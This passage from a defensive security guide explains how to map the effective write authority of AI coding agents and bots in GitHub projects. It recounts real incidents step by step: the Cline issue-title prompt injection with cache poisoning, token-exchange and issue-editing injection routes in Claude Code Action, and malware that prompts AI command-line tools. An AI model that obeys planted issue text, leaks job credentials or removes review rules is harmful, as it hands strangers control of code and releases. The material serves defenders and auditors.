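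The largest of these studies, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), tested existing scanners. It collected 64,611 different servers and got more than 37,000 running, using AI agents to repair installation faults. The scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results. The alerts cover security risks in general, so these results don't give an error rate for detecting write access. But scanners that flag nearly every server give a reviewer little help in deciding which to examine first.

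Scanners also miss threats. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One scanner, Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, detected only four, all of which had poisoned descriptions. Scanners may have improved since then, but the result shows that a clean report can be weak evidence that a server's code is safe.

Language models can review code too, though early results contained many false alarms. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a study of 19,000 servers, an agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious errors, and the researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining cases to a third agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It kept 438, and Trend Micro confirmed 93 of those by hand, or about 4% of the sample. Much stronger models now exist, so a repeat might well give better results.

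Many servers never get a full test. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) tried to start 7,222 open-source servers and succeeded with 86.3% of those written in Python but only 11.9% of those written in Rust. It catalogued 21,097 servers in all, and its static analysis returned results for 4,292. If a server is missing from a scanner's results, Ana should treat it as unexamined.

### When a server changes after approval

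Suppose Ana reviews a tool server in September, finds that it can only list issues and read files, and approves it. In October, the server's author adds a tool that merges pull requests. If her settings always start the latest version, her agent gets the new tool the next time it runs, even though nobody at Tidetable has changed anything. Her classic token already permits merging, so the agent can immediately use the new tool to merge any pull request that meets the review rule.

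The author in this example may only have wanted to add a useful feature. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes attackers who modify a server after people have come to trust it. It also mentions an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly sent attackers a copy of every message it sent. A user who looked at the tool list would have seen an ordinary tool for sending email.

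A listing in the official MCP registry offers little protection. According to Errico and colleagues, to list a server, someone only has to prove that they own its GitHub repository or web domain, and nobody reviews the code. Shen and colleagues add that MCP doesn't require a check that a server's content still matches what its users approved.

An MCP server can notify clients when its tool list changes, but under the July revision a client receives these notices only if it asks for them, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The revision also lets clients keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests, so a client may keep using an old list. Neither feature would reveal a change like the one in the Postmark server if the tool kept its name and description.

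For a server on her own laptop, Ana can set an exact version and review each update before installing it. She should save a copy of the tool list, including the descriptions, inputs and annotations, and a checksum of the program (a short code that changes if the file does). Setting an exact version also holds back security updates, so she needs to check for them regularly.

Ana has less control over a server someone else runs. The operator can change its code at any time, and *Exposed by Design* notes that running servers can differ from their published code because of different versions, added software or the operator's settings. She can compare the tool lists, but she can't inspect the program behind them. The credential is the only part she still controls. If it can only read Tidetable, a merge tool added in October will fail when it calls GitHub, even if Ana never notices the tool.

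## How do you trace indirect routes to a write?

The intersection rule covers only what an agent can do directly with each tool. To find indirect routes, Ana has to connect the records in her inventory.

She can draw the connections as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In a privilege map, the nodes are agents, credentials, jobs, files and other resources. An edge from a job to a website means that whoever controls the job can change the website. A path is a series of edges that leads from one node to another. SpecterOps' *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025) gives an example in which a user belongs to a group, and the group has full control of a domain, a company's central directory of accounts. The user has a path to the domain through the group, even though no edge joins them directly.

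Some edges in a privilege map come from permissions and others from the movement of information. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom, and another of where content came from and where it can flow. The map needs both, because an agent without release permission can still affect a release by saving a bad file where a release job will pick it up.

### Applying rules until nothing new appears

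A path is easy to follow if each edge is enough by itself. But to merge into Tidetable's `main`, an agent needs both write access and an approving review, and a simple edge can't express "both". Ana can handle such cases by writing the map as facts and rules. "The coding agent can write to side branches" is a fact. A rule has the form "whoever has these permissions gains that one". For each agent, she then does the following:

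1. List everything the agent starts with, including its tools, its credentials and the files it can read.
2. Find every rule whose conditions are all on the list.
3. Add the permissions that those rules give.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass adds nothing.

The finished list is the agent's effective authority, provided the facts and rules are correct and complete. If S is the current list and T(S) is S plus everything the rules add to it, the calculation stops when T(S) = S.

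The process always stops because the map has a finite number of agents, operations and resources. With three agents, ten operations and 20 resources, there are at most 3 × 10 × 20 = 600 facts of the form "this agent can do this to that resource". No pass removes a fact, and every pass except the last adds at least one, so there can be at most 601 passes. An agent may be able to create any number of new branches, but Ana can keep the number of resources finite by using a single entry for "any new branch", as long as the same rules apply to all of them.

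### Protections that an agent can remove

A rule such as "an agent with write access can change `main` if no review rule blocks it" can give the wrong answer, because the agent may remove a review rule that blocked it at the start. Ana should therefore count the review rule as an obstacle only if the agent can neither satisfy it nor edit it. Once the agent's list includes permission to edit the rule, either directly or through a role it can give itself, the calculation marks `main` as open to that agent.

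The calculation also assumes that an agent keeps every permission it gains, which isn't always true. An agent that deletes a repository can no longer deploy from it, and a token may expire before the agent uses it. The list may therefore include combinations that the agent couldn't carry out. For a security review, that is better than leaving out a combination that works.

### An example with three agents

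Suppose Tidetable now has a second repository, called infrastructure, whose files define the project's cloud servers and access policies. After every change to that repository's `main` branch, a workflow applies the files, using a cloud role that trusts the branch. In both repositories, a merge into `main` requires one approving review, and administrators have to follow this rule too. Three agents work on the project:

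- The triage agent is Ben's labelling agent, which runs in a workflow whenever somebody opens an issue. It has a shell and a token that can read the code and label issues. Its job saves downloaded packages in a cache that the release job also uses.
- The coding agent is Ana's. She has switched on only the tools for reading issues, editing side branches and opening pull requests. But its shell can read her classic token, which has administrator rights on both repositories.
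- The review bot comments on pull requests and can approve them. The example assumes that its approval counts towards the required review.

The release job can update the website and publish the package, but its own token can only read the code. In this simplified example, the agents can't reach any other credentials, labels don't start any jobs, the agents' settings are stored outside the repositories, and the coding agent's pull request is the only one open.

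According to their declared permissions, the agents can make very few changes:

| Agent | Code | Policy | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | None | None | None |
| Coding agent | Side branches | None | None |
| Review bot | None | None | None |

To work out their effective authority, Ana writes down these rules:

| An agent that has | Gains |
|---|---|
| A shell, and a file with a token that the shell can read | Everything the token permits |
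| A shell in a job that saves the cache | Write access to the cache |
| Write access to the cache | Control of the release job, which installs packages from it |
| Administrator rights on a repository | Permission to edit its review rule |
| Write access to a repository, and permission to edit its review rule | Write access to its `main` |
| Write access to a repository, and an approval that counts | Write access to its `main` |
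| Write access to Tidetable's `main` | Control of the release job |
| Control of the release job | Write access to the website and the package |
| Write access to infrastructure's `main` | Use of the cloud role, which can change servers and access policies |

The coding agent starts with a shell and a readable token. The first pass adds administrator rights and write access on both repositories, and the second adds permission to edit both review rules. The third adds write access to both `main` branches. The fourth adds the release job and the cloud role, and the fifth adds the website and the package. The sixth pass adds nothing, so the calculation stops.

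For the triage agent, the passes add the cache, then the release job, then the website and the package. They add nothing for the review bot, because no rule adds anything for an approval alone.

| Agent | Code | Policy | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | None | None | Website and package |
| Coding agent | Both repositories, including `main` | Review rules and cloud access policies | Website, package and cloud servers |
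| Review bot | None | None | None |

The triage agent has the weakest token of the three but can still replace the public website. The change would leave no trace in the repository, because the bad file goes straight from the cache into the release. A stranger could do the same by planting instructions in an issue, if the triage agent followed them.

Ana removes the shared cache, so the release job downloads its own packages. She replaces the classic token with a fine-grained one that has Contents (write) and Pull requests (write) for the Tidetable repository only. Then she reruns the calculation with an extra row for the coding agent and the review bot together.

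| Agent | Code | Policy | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | None | None | None |
| Coding agent | Tidetable's side branches | None | None |
| Review bot | None | None | None |
| Coding agent and review bot together | Tidetable, including `main` | None | Website and package |

Ana needed both changes. If she had only removed the cache, the coding agent could still have changed everything, and if she had only narrowed the token, the triage agent could still have changed the website.

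The result also depends on the assumption about open pull requests. If Ben had one open, the coding agent could push a change to his branch, approve the pull request from Ana's account and merge it without the review bot. GitHub has a setting that prevents this by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push. SpecterOps publishes a search for branches where the setting is off.

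### Why two agents can reach more than either alone

Merging a change requires permission to write it and permission to approve it. The coding agent has only the first permission and the review bot has only the second, so the merge rule applies only when Ana puts both agents' permissions on one list. A combined list always shows every route that the separate lists show, plus any route that needs permissions from both agents.

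The coding agent reads issues that strangers write, and the bot reads pull requests that the coding agent writes. A stranger's text could therefore reach the bot through the coding agent and lead the bot to approve a pull request, even if the two agents don't intend to cooperate.

With 20 agents there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups, but Ana doesn't have to check each one. She can run the calculation once with everything the agents hold together. If the result contains only writes already found for individual agents, no group adds anything. If it contains a new write, she can remove agents one at a time to find a small group that can still make that change.

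Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to search for risky combinations in a large company. The method works as follows:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree, from the whole company down through divisions, departments and teams.
2. Calculate a distance between every two resources, which is larger if they are far apart in the tree or sensitive.
3. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Keep the arrow only if the agents' permissions span at least a chosen distance.
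4. Look for pairs in which one agent approves the other's access and either of them can influence the other, directly or through other agents. Look also for agents that connect areas the company wants to keep separate.

The distance between two different resources is F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both, with the whole company as level 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. In Parisel's example, a sensitive finance resource and a sensitive engineering resource belong to the same division, so D is 1. F is 1.75, which makes the distance 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. If both belonged to the same team, D would be 3 and the distance would be about 0.014.

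The example has ten invented agents. Parisel sets the threshold for keeping an arrow equal to the distance between finance and engineering, and allows any one agent's permissions to span at most 0.5. Two agents exceed that limit. Among the others, two pairs fail when combined, although each agent is within the limit on its own. In one of these pairs, one agent submits evidence to a queue, and the other reads the queue before deciding whether to give the first agent access to a release. Tidetable's coding agent and review bot have much the same relationship.

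The example covers only some of the failures that the method looks for, leaving out, for instance, agents that connect areas the company wants to keep separate. Parisel did not test the method on a real company, so it is unknown how many useful warnings it would give. The method also has two weaknesses for finding write paths. The distance depends on where resources are and ignores what an agent does to them, so reading a file and deleting it count the same. The threshold also removes short-range influence. Tidetable's cache and release job belong to one small project, so a threshold meant to catch links between departments would probably drop the arrow from the triage agent to the release. The method seems better suited to ranking combinations in a large organisation than to finding every route to a write.

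Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined authority as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents. A service normally checks one request from one account at a time, so it doesn't check what several agents' permissions allow in combination.

### What access-control theory says about the calculation

Ana's calculation always gives an answer, but no method can determine, for every possible permission system, whether some series of commands could ever give somebody a particular permission. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They described a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permissions in the cells. Commands can add or delete permissions and create or destroy rows and columns if the table already contains certain permissions.

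The proof constructs commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, using the cells of the table as the machine's memory. A certain permission appears only if the machine stops. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will stop, so no program can determine for every system whether a given permission can appear.

The imitation works only if the commands can create new objects without limit, because the machine may need any amount of memory. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question has a computable answer when commands can't create anything, although the computation may take impractically long. Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that the question remains unanswerable in general if commands can create objects, even if deletion is banned. Ana's map has a fixed list of resources, which guarantees an answer, and no rule that takes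 a permission away, which makes the answer quick to compute.

The take-grant model, also from the 1970s, has only four rules. An actor with the "take" right over another can copy any permission the other has. An actor with the "grant" right over another can pass its own permissions to the other. The other two rules let actors create objects and give up permissions.

*A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that a program can determine whether one actor could gain another's permission in time proportional to the size of the graph. If every node is an actor, the program only has to check whether a chain of take and grant edges, pointing in either direction, connects the two. This assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates.

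Some of Tidetable's edges fit this model. A shell that can read a token file acts like "take", and permission to put a key in another agent's settings acts like "grant". But the model has no rule that requires both write access and someone else's approval, so it can't represent a review requirement. Ana's own rules can represent one, and her calculation is still fast.

### BloodHound's GitHub extension

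BloodHound, a program from SpecterOps, finds such paths in an organisation's actual settings. It began with company account directories, and SpecterOps announced a GitHub extension in March 2026. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) argues that reviews of individual settings miss how they combine. It mentions an intrusion in which attackers used a stored token and a cloud role to get from a GitHub account to a production cloud.

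An edge in BloodHound is traversable if someone who controls its starting point can use it to take control of its end point. SpecterOps explains that the path search follows only traversable edges. Write access to a repository, for example, is non-traversable because branch protection may still block a push. BloodHound evaluates combinations of permissions in advance, and if they are sufficient together, it adds a traversable edge, called a computed edge. This handles cases where two conditions must both hold, which a simple edge can't express.

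These traversable edges are especially useful for finding write paths:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GH_CanWriteBranch` | A role, user or team can push to this branch |
| `GH_CanEditProtection` | A role can change or remove the rules that protect a branch |
| `GH_CanAccessSecret` | A workflow job can use a secret that its file refers to |
| `GH_CanDeployToEnvironment` | A repository, branch, role or reviewer can deploy to this environment |
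| `GH_CanAssumeIdentity` | Jobs from this repository, branch or environment can use an Azure or AWS identity |

SpecterOps' *Computed Edges* explains when BloodHound draws an edge showing that an account can write to a branch. BloodHound checks a merge gate, which is closed if the branch requires reviews or is locked, and a push gate, which is closed if only certain people may push. The account needs a way through both gates, and BloodHound records the reason it has access, such as "admin" or "no protection".

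BloodHound has separate edges for writing to a branch and editing its protection, which matters for Ana's coding agent in the original setup. The review rule applies to administrators, so BloodHound would draw no `GH_CanWriteBranch` edge from the administrator role to `main`. It would draw a `GH_CanEditProtection` edge, because an administrator can remove the rule and then push. A reviewer who searched only for write edges would miss this route.

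The model of the gates is based on test pushes to live GitHub repositories, which SpecterOps' *Mitigating Controls* describes. Besides accounts with ordinary write access, the testers used accounts with one of two special permissions:

| Protection | Ordinary write access | `bypass_branch_protection` | `push_protected_branch` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reviews | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Locked branch | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
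| Restricted pushes | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Restricted pushes and no new branches | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

GitHub's setting for enforcing branch protection rules on administrators only blocks bypasses of the merge requirements. In the tests, it cancelled the effect of `bypass_branch_protection`, but administrators and accounts with `push_protected_branch` could still bypass push restrictions.

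A review requirement also didn't stop a user with write access from creating a new branch, adding a workflow there and reading the repository's secrets without merging anything. Only a rule for all branch names that both restricted pushes and blocked new branches prevented this. When the testers turned on the block on new branches without the push restriction, GitHub accepted the request and then silently turned the block off.

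In BloodHound's model, enforcing the rules on administrators cancels named users' exemptions from review but not their permission to push. The test report marks both behaviors as untested but likely.

BloodHound also draws a traversable edge from each repository to every secret available there because, as SpecterOps' *GH_HasSecret* explains, anyone who can push code can write a workflow that reveals the secret when it runs. Token permissions can narrow this route, since a fine-grained token without Workflows (write), like the coding agent's new one, can't add the workflow file.

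BloodHound's deployment edge accounts for branch limits, required reviewers and administrators' power to bypass them. According to SpecterOps' *GH_CanDeployToEnvironment*, a reviewer who can approve their own deployment gets this edge only if the same account can also supply the code. If the environment forbids self-approval, BloodHound draws no edge for the reviewer, because the model doesn't yet cover routes that need two accounts. Two agents could therefore deploy together, with one supplying the code and the other approving the deployment, and BloodHound would show no path.

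### Adding agents to the graph

Version 1.4.0 of BloodHound's GitHub extension has no node for an AI agent or a cache, so it would not find the triage agent's route to the website. The graph does include tokens, but SpecterOps' *GH_CanAccess* classes the edge from a token to its repositories as non-traversable, so a search that starts from an agent's token won't reach them.

If an agent has a broad classic token, Ana can start the search from her own account. Starting there would overstate the reach of an agent with a fine-grained token. BloodHound lists a fine-grained token's permissions in entries like `contents:write`, and she can use these to work out the agent's edges herself. SpecterOps lets users upload their own nodes and edges, so she could add the three agents, the cache and the files that each shell can read.

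Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026) reports that BloodHound gained support for AWS in July, along with an extension for Microsoft's Copilot agents and other AI identities. This helps with agents that have an identity in Microsoft's access system, but Ana's coding agent has none because it uses her token.

A map of a large company can become too crowded to read. In *Taming the Attack Graph*, Crandell (2025) suggests treating a platform as one node once a path reaches its highest administrator, since everything on the platform is then within reach. Crandell also recommends looking for "credential watering holes", places like password vaults and shared folders that hold keys to many systems. During a security test, Crandell's team used a GitHub administrator's token to read alerts about leaked secrets, and found working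 Google Cloud credentials among them. If an agent can read the keys in such a place, the map needs an edge from the agent to every system those keys open.

### False alarms

Some edges on a map will be wrong because the rule behind them leaves out a condition. One of SpecterOps' ready-made searches lists every secret in repositories where a user has write access. If a repository blocks new branches, this search can return secrets that the user can't get. Another search first checks whether the user can create a branch, so its results are more reliable.

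BloodHound may also report a branch as unprotected when it isn't. The extension has a node for classic branch protection rules but none for rulesets, GitHub's newer way of protecting branches. If only a ruleset protects `main`, Ana should check the branch's settings before trusting a write edge.

Whether a condition matters can depend on what the agent can change. SpecterOps warns that a job with `id-token: write` may never use the identity token, and that someone has to examine its steps to find out. That check matters for an agent that can only start the job. But an agent that can edit the job can add a step that uses the token, even if no current step does.

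Marking uncertain edges instead of deleting them helps Ana decide which ones to check. Documentation on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for the Go programming language, describes a tool that collects data for BloodHound and labels some edges as possible but not guaranteed. The tool includes these edges in paths by default, and users can switch them off. Ana can run her calculation with and without the uncertain edges. If the results are the same, she doesn't need to resolve those edges. If a route to production appears only when an uncertain edge is included, she should check that edge first.

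### Missing edges

A missing edge is more dangerous than a false alarm, because it makes an agent that has a route look like one that doesn't. Workflow files are a common source of gaps, since some of their values exist only once a job runs. One workflow analyser, whose source code is on the Rust documentation site Docs.rs, marks the graph as partial when it meets such a value. It does the same when a file contains several documents, because it reads only the first. A map that Ana makes by hand should have the same kind of mark, so that nobody takes the absence of a route on the map as proof that none exists.

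Shared workflows also cause gaps in the map. If Tidetable's release job calls a workflow in another repository, that workflow may contain the steps that use the cloud role. People who can change the shared workflow can change the release, and they may not appear anywhere in Tidetable's settings.

To look for missing edges, Ana can take last month's merges, releases and settings changes and check that the map contains a path to each one from whoever made it. A release with no matching path means she has left out an account, a credential or a rule. She can also set up a test repository with a known indirect route, such as a shared cache, and check that her method finds it. These checks won't reveal a route that nobody has used or thought of.

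### Confirming an edge

The most direct evidence that an edge exists is a test that makes a harmless change with the agent's own credential. For edges that lead to `main`, policy or production, Ana should run the test in a copy of the repository with the same settings, because even a brief gap in the real protection could let a bad change through.

| Edge to confirm | Harmless test |
|---|---|
| Agent to side branch | Create a branch with an obvious test name, then delete it |
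| Agent to `main` | Push a blank line to `main` in the copy |
| Agent to review rule | Remove the rule in the copy |
| Triage agent to release job, through the cache | Have the triage job save a text file in the copy's cache, and have a release job without credentials look for it |
| Job to cloud role | Request the role and ask the provider which identity the job now has |

SpecterOps' push tests are a good model because the testers varied the protections systematically and recorded GitHub's reply. The reply shows which protection blocked the push, which a record of the failure alone would not. "Changes must be made through a pull request" comes from the review requirement, and "You're not authorized to push" comes from the push restriction. If Ana's agent gets the first message, an approval from the review bot might be all it needs.

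She should also read each setting back after changing it, since GitHub can accept a setting and then drop it, as it did with the block on new branches. She should record the date and current settings with each confirmed edge, because the result holds only while those settings stay the same.

Logs can confirm an edge without a test. CraftedSignal's *GitHub Classic Branch Protection Rule Disabled* (2024) describes an alert based on GitHub's audit log, which records the time, repository and account when somebody deletes a classic branch protection rule. If the log shows that Ana's account deleted such a rule last month, the edge from her account to the rule existed then. The entry doesn't show whether Ana or her agent did it, so she has to compare the time with the agent's records.

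An empty log proves much less, because a route that nobody has used leaves no entries. Before an incident, the log of Ana's coding agent would show only branches and pull requests, even though its token could remove the review rule. She needs the test to check an edge that has never appeared in a log.

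## Which write paths were missed in real deployments?

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow much like Tidetable's triage agent. Two months later, somebody used one of Cline's publishing tokens to release an unauthorised version of the program. The workflow's own token couldn't change code, so a reviewer who checked only that token would have seen little risk.

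### Cline: a cache shared by two jobs

Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow ran Claude with a shell tool and put the issue's title into Claude's instructions. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the job could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code.

The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how a stranger could get from there to a public release. He published the route under the name adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*:

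1. A stranger opens an issue with a title that leads Claude to run the stranger's program.
2. The program puts altered packages in the repository's cache.
3. The nightly release job, which starts at about 2 a.m. UTC, restores the packages and runs the stranger's code.
4. That code copies the job's three publishing tokens. One is for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and two are for marketplaces that distribute code editor extensions.
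5. The stranger publishes a new version of Cline.

The overlooked link between Cline's two jobs was the cache. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that workflow runs share caches based on their branch, regardless of workflow or job, and both jobs ran on the default branch. At the time, a job could write to the cache even if its workflow file didn't mention caching, so a reviewer couldn't have found the link by reading the triage workflow alone.

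The triage job still couldn't replace a cache entry directly, because entries can't be overwritten and deleting one requires the Actions (write) permission, which the job lacked. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a repository exceeds its cache limit, which is 10 GB by default. An attacker can therefore fill the cache to force out the real entries, then save altered ones under the same names.

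A change at GitHub made this easier without anyone at Cline changing a setting. GitHub used to remove surplus cache entries once every 24 hours. *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (GitHub, 2025) announced that it would do so every hour from November. Khan and Rizwan both describe removal after the change as immediate, while GitHub's November 20 notice (2025) calls it automatic and gives no interval. Even hourly removal would leave plenty of time before the next nightly release.

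The nightly tokens also gave more access than their name suggested, like the domain token at PocketOS. Anyone who had them could publish a production release directly, bypassing Cline's separate production workflow, which didn't use the cache and required a maintainer's approval. This was possible because the two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, not to one extension, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production versions. On npm, both versions belonged to the same package.

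### What is known about the intruder

Khan tested the first step in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Claude key, and Claude ran his program in every attempt. In a later statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stresses that he did not run overt tests on Cline's own repository. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and the marketplaces' token rules. He had already used the cache technique successfully in other vulnerability reports.

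Someone else seems to have gone further. Between January 31 and February 3, 2026, several of Cline's nightly release runs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a trace of his published tool for testing cache attacks. On February 10, the day after he made the flaw public, someone emailed him anonymously, claiming to have working npm and marketplace tokens for Cline.

A week later, somebody published the unauthorised release. Khan presumes this person exploited the same flaw and calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but he has no proof of either. Rizwan also describes the cache route as something an attacker could have used. An outsider certainly had a working npm token, and probably got it through the triage agent.

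Cline had several chances to prevent the release. Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and tried three more times to reach the company, without getting a substantive reply. When he published his findings on February 9, Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it didn't include the exposed one. On February 11 Cline assured Khan that it had revoked every earlier token.

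At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, according to its report in the AI Incident Database. Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version, mark the bad one as deprecated and revoke the right token.

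Rizwan reports that no user received malicious code and that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. The damage was low because the intruder chose not to publish a harmful package, which the token would have allowed.

Cline has since removed the triage workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. Either step alone blocks the route Khan described. Cline now publishes to npm through OIDC, so there is no long-lived npm token to steal. When staff revoke a credential, they must test that it no longer works as well as check a management page. Khan also recommended a separate publisher and package name for nightly versions, so that their tokens could not affect production, but Rizwan does not list this among the fixes.

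GitHub also changed its platform so that a run gets read-only access to the default branch's cache if it runs from that branch and people outside the project can trigger it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, June 2026). Issue-triage jobs like Cline's and Tidetable's meet both conditions, so GitHub would now block the route from Tidetable's triage agent to the release job.

The new rule sets cache access by what starts a run, regardless of what the agent reads. Scheduled jobs keep full access. If Ben changed his labelling agent to process the day's new issues each night, it would read the same text from strangers and could write to the cache again.

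### Claude Code Action: read access that became write access

Cline's workflow used Claude Code Action, an Anthropic component that runs Claude Code inside GitHub workflows. In January 2026, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security reported other routes through the same component. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) described them in June, after Anthropic had made fixes.

The default workflow for new users gave the job read access to code, issues, pull requests and earlier workflow runs. It also included `id-token: write`. Here the service that accepted the job's identity token was Anthropic's own server, not a cloud provider:

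1. The job requested an identity token from GitHub and sent it to Anthropic's server.
2. The server verified the token.
3. It returned a new token for the Claude GitHub App, which the repository's owner had installed during setup.
4. The new token could write code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

The job therefore declared permission to read code but could also rewrite it. Anthropic had designed the exchange this way because Claude needs write access to make the changes that maintainers request. A check on who could start the job protected the repository. By default, it allowed only users who already had write access.

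RyotaK found that this check also let every GitHub App through. Administrators normally choose which apps to install, but an app can open issues in any public repository, even one where it isn't installed. A stranger could therefore create an app, use it to open an issue, and trigger Claude with text of their choosing. Claude Code Action also checked whether the account belonged to a person, but only when Claude was responding to a mention. Workflows that gave Claude a fixed task, such as sorting issues, skipped this second check.

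If Claude followed the planted text, it could copy the credentials for requesting an identity token into the public issue. The stranger could then use them to repeat the exchange and receive the token that grants write access to the code. Anthropic ran a similar workflow on Claude Code Action's own repository, so a successful attack there could have changed the action for every project that used it.

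### From editing issues to writing code

RyotaK's second route didn't require an app. Anthropic's Claude Code repository had a triage workflow that, like Cline's, anyone could start, and its job token could write to issues. Anthropic's documentation warned that letting anyone start a workflow was risky, but gave issue labelling with only permission to write to issues as an example of a use limited enough to allow it.

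On GitHub, however, permission to write to issues includes editing other people's. RyotaK showed how a stranger could use that to borrow the authority of the default workflow:

1. The stranger opens an issue that leads the triage agent to reveal its job token in the run's summary, which anyone can read.
2. A maintainer opens another issue and asks Claude for a change. This starts the default workflow.
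3. The stranger uses the job token to edit the maintainer's issue before Claude reads it.
4. The default workflow passes the permission check, because a maintainer started it, and Claude reads the stranger's text.
5. The stranger obtains the second job's identity credentials and exchanges them for the token that writes code.

The attack would have been hard to time, because GitHub revokes a job's token when the job finishes. Still, a reviewer who read only one of the two workflow files would not have seen how a stranger could reach the code, because one job could change the text of an issue and the other treated that text as a maintainer's request. Many projects copied the triage workflow because Anthropic had published it as an example.

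Anthropic fixed the app check four days after RyotaK's report. Over the following months it switched off the public summary by default, restricted the GitHub commands that Claude could run, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run was triggered. According to Anthropic's release notes for version 1.0.77, when outsiders can start a workflow, the programs Claude launches there no longer receive Anthropic or cloud credentials, although Claude Code keeps them for its own requests.

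Researchers soon found gaps in two of these repairs. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that Claude's file-reading tool ran inside Claude Code itself, so it could still reach the credentials that Anthropic had removed from other programs. Anthropic blocked this on May 5.

The other gap was in the rule about later edits. Some projects start Claude by adding a label to an issue. Jha explains in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that the action excluded comments posted after that label was last added, but didn't check whether the person who last added it had started the run. A collaborator with GitHub's Triage role, who was not allowed to start Claude, could wait for a maintainer to start it, post a comment, then remove and re-add the label. The action would then accept the comment as part of the maintainer's request.

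Jha's company, CodeAnt AI, sells security testing, but Anthropic confirmed the flaw and rated it High. The tests ran the action's real code against simulated GitHub responses. By August 24 there was no confirmed fix.

The repairs that RyotaK lists limit who can start the job, what it reads and what it can leak, but none of them removes the exchange. A project that uses the action with its default settings should therefore record an edge from the job to the project's code, whatever the workflow file declares.

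### From a GitHub job to an AWS administrator

In its Cloud Threat Horizons Report for the first half of 2026, Google describes an intrusion at an unnamed company in 2025. Its incident response firm, Mandiant, investigated. The attackers went from one developer's GitHub token to full control of the company's AWS account in less than 72 hours:

1. Malware on a developer's computer stole a GitHub personal access token.
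2. The attackers used the token to enter the company's GitHub repositories. There they ran a tool that plants workflows to collect secrets, and obtained the credentials of a service account.
3. They used the service account to run a job that could take on an AWS role through OIDC. AWS gave them temporary credentials for that role.
4. The role could create cloud resources from a template, including new access roles. The attackers created a role with administrator rights.
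5. They copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public.

The trust link used OIDC, like the one between GitHub and Ana's cloud provider, so any job that met the role's conditions could use the role, even if an intruder had written the job's steps. Google does not describe those conditions, so it is unclear whether stricter ones would have stopped the attackers. Google does conclude that the role had far too many permissions.

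The company had overlooked that anyone who controlled the service account could use the cloud role, and that anyone who used the cloud role could become an administrator. The role's name indicated that it was for deploying infrastructure through CloudFormation, AWS's service for creating resources from templates. A reviewer who relied on the name would have classed the role as a deployment permission. But it could also create roles, which made it a policy permission, and the most powerful one in the account.

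AI played a small part in this incident. The malware came from altered versions of Nx, a build tool with 4.6 million downloads a week. According to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, it used the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q to look for valuable files on developers' machines. Google found that the malware had also tried this on the victim's computer, prompting the AI tool for a list of configuration files. The malware could also collect tokens without AI, so the AI search may not have exposed the victim's token.

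Google does not report any use of AI after that. The tool that collected secrets and requested the AWS credentials is an ordinary program. The case is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave, but it is good evidence that the path exists, and any agent that could read the developer's token could use it.

The attack on Nx, as Nx describes it, was similar to the Cline case. Attackers opened a pull request with commands in its title, and a workflow that checked titles ran them. The flaw was in a script that handled the title unsafely, and no language model was involved. The workflow's token had write access because the repository was created before GitHub switched to read-only defaults.

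The victim noticed the intrusion after three days and removed the attackers' access. To prevent a repeat, Google recommends short-lived, fine-grained GitHub tokens and an alert whenever an automated account creates an administrator role. It also recommends letting a deployment role update existing resources but not create new sets of them, and giving it no standing permission to create access roles. The last measure matters most, because an update to an existing template can also add a role.

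### GitInject: testing agents in live workflows

Cases like these show that a route exists but not how common it is. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, tested several companies' agents in real GitHub workflows. For each test, their program does the following:

1. It creates a temporary repository and installs a workflow that runs an agent.
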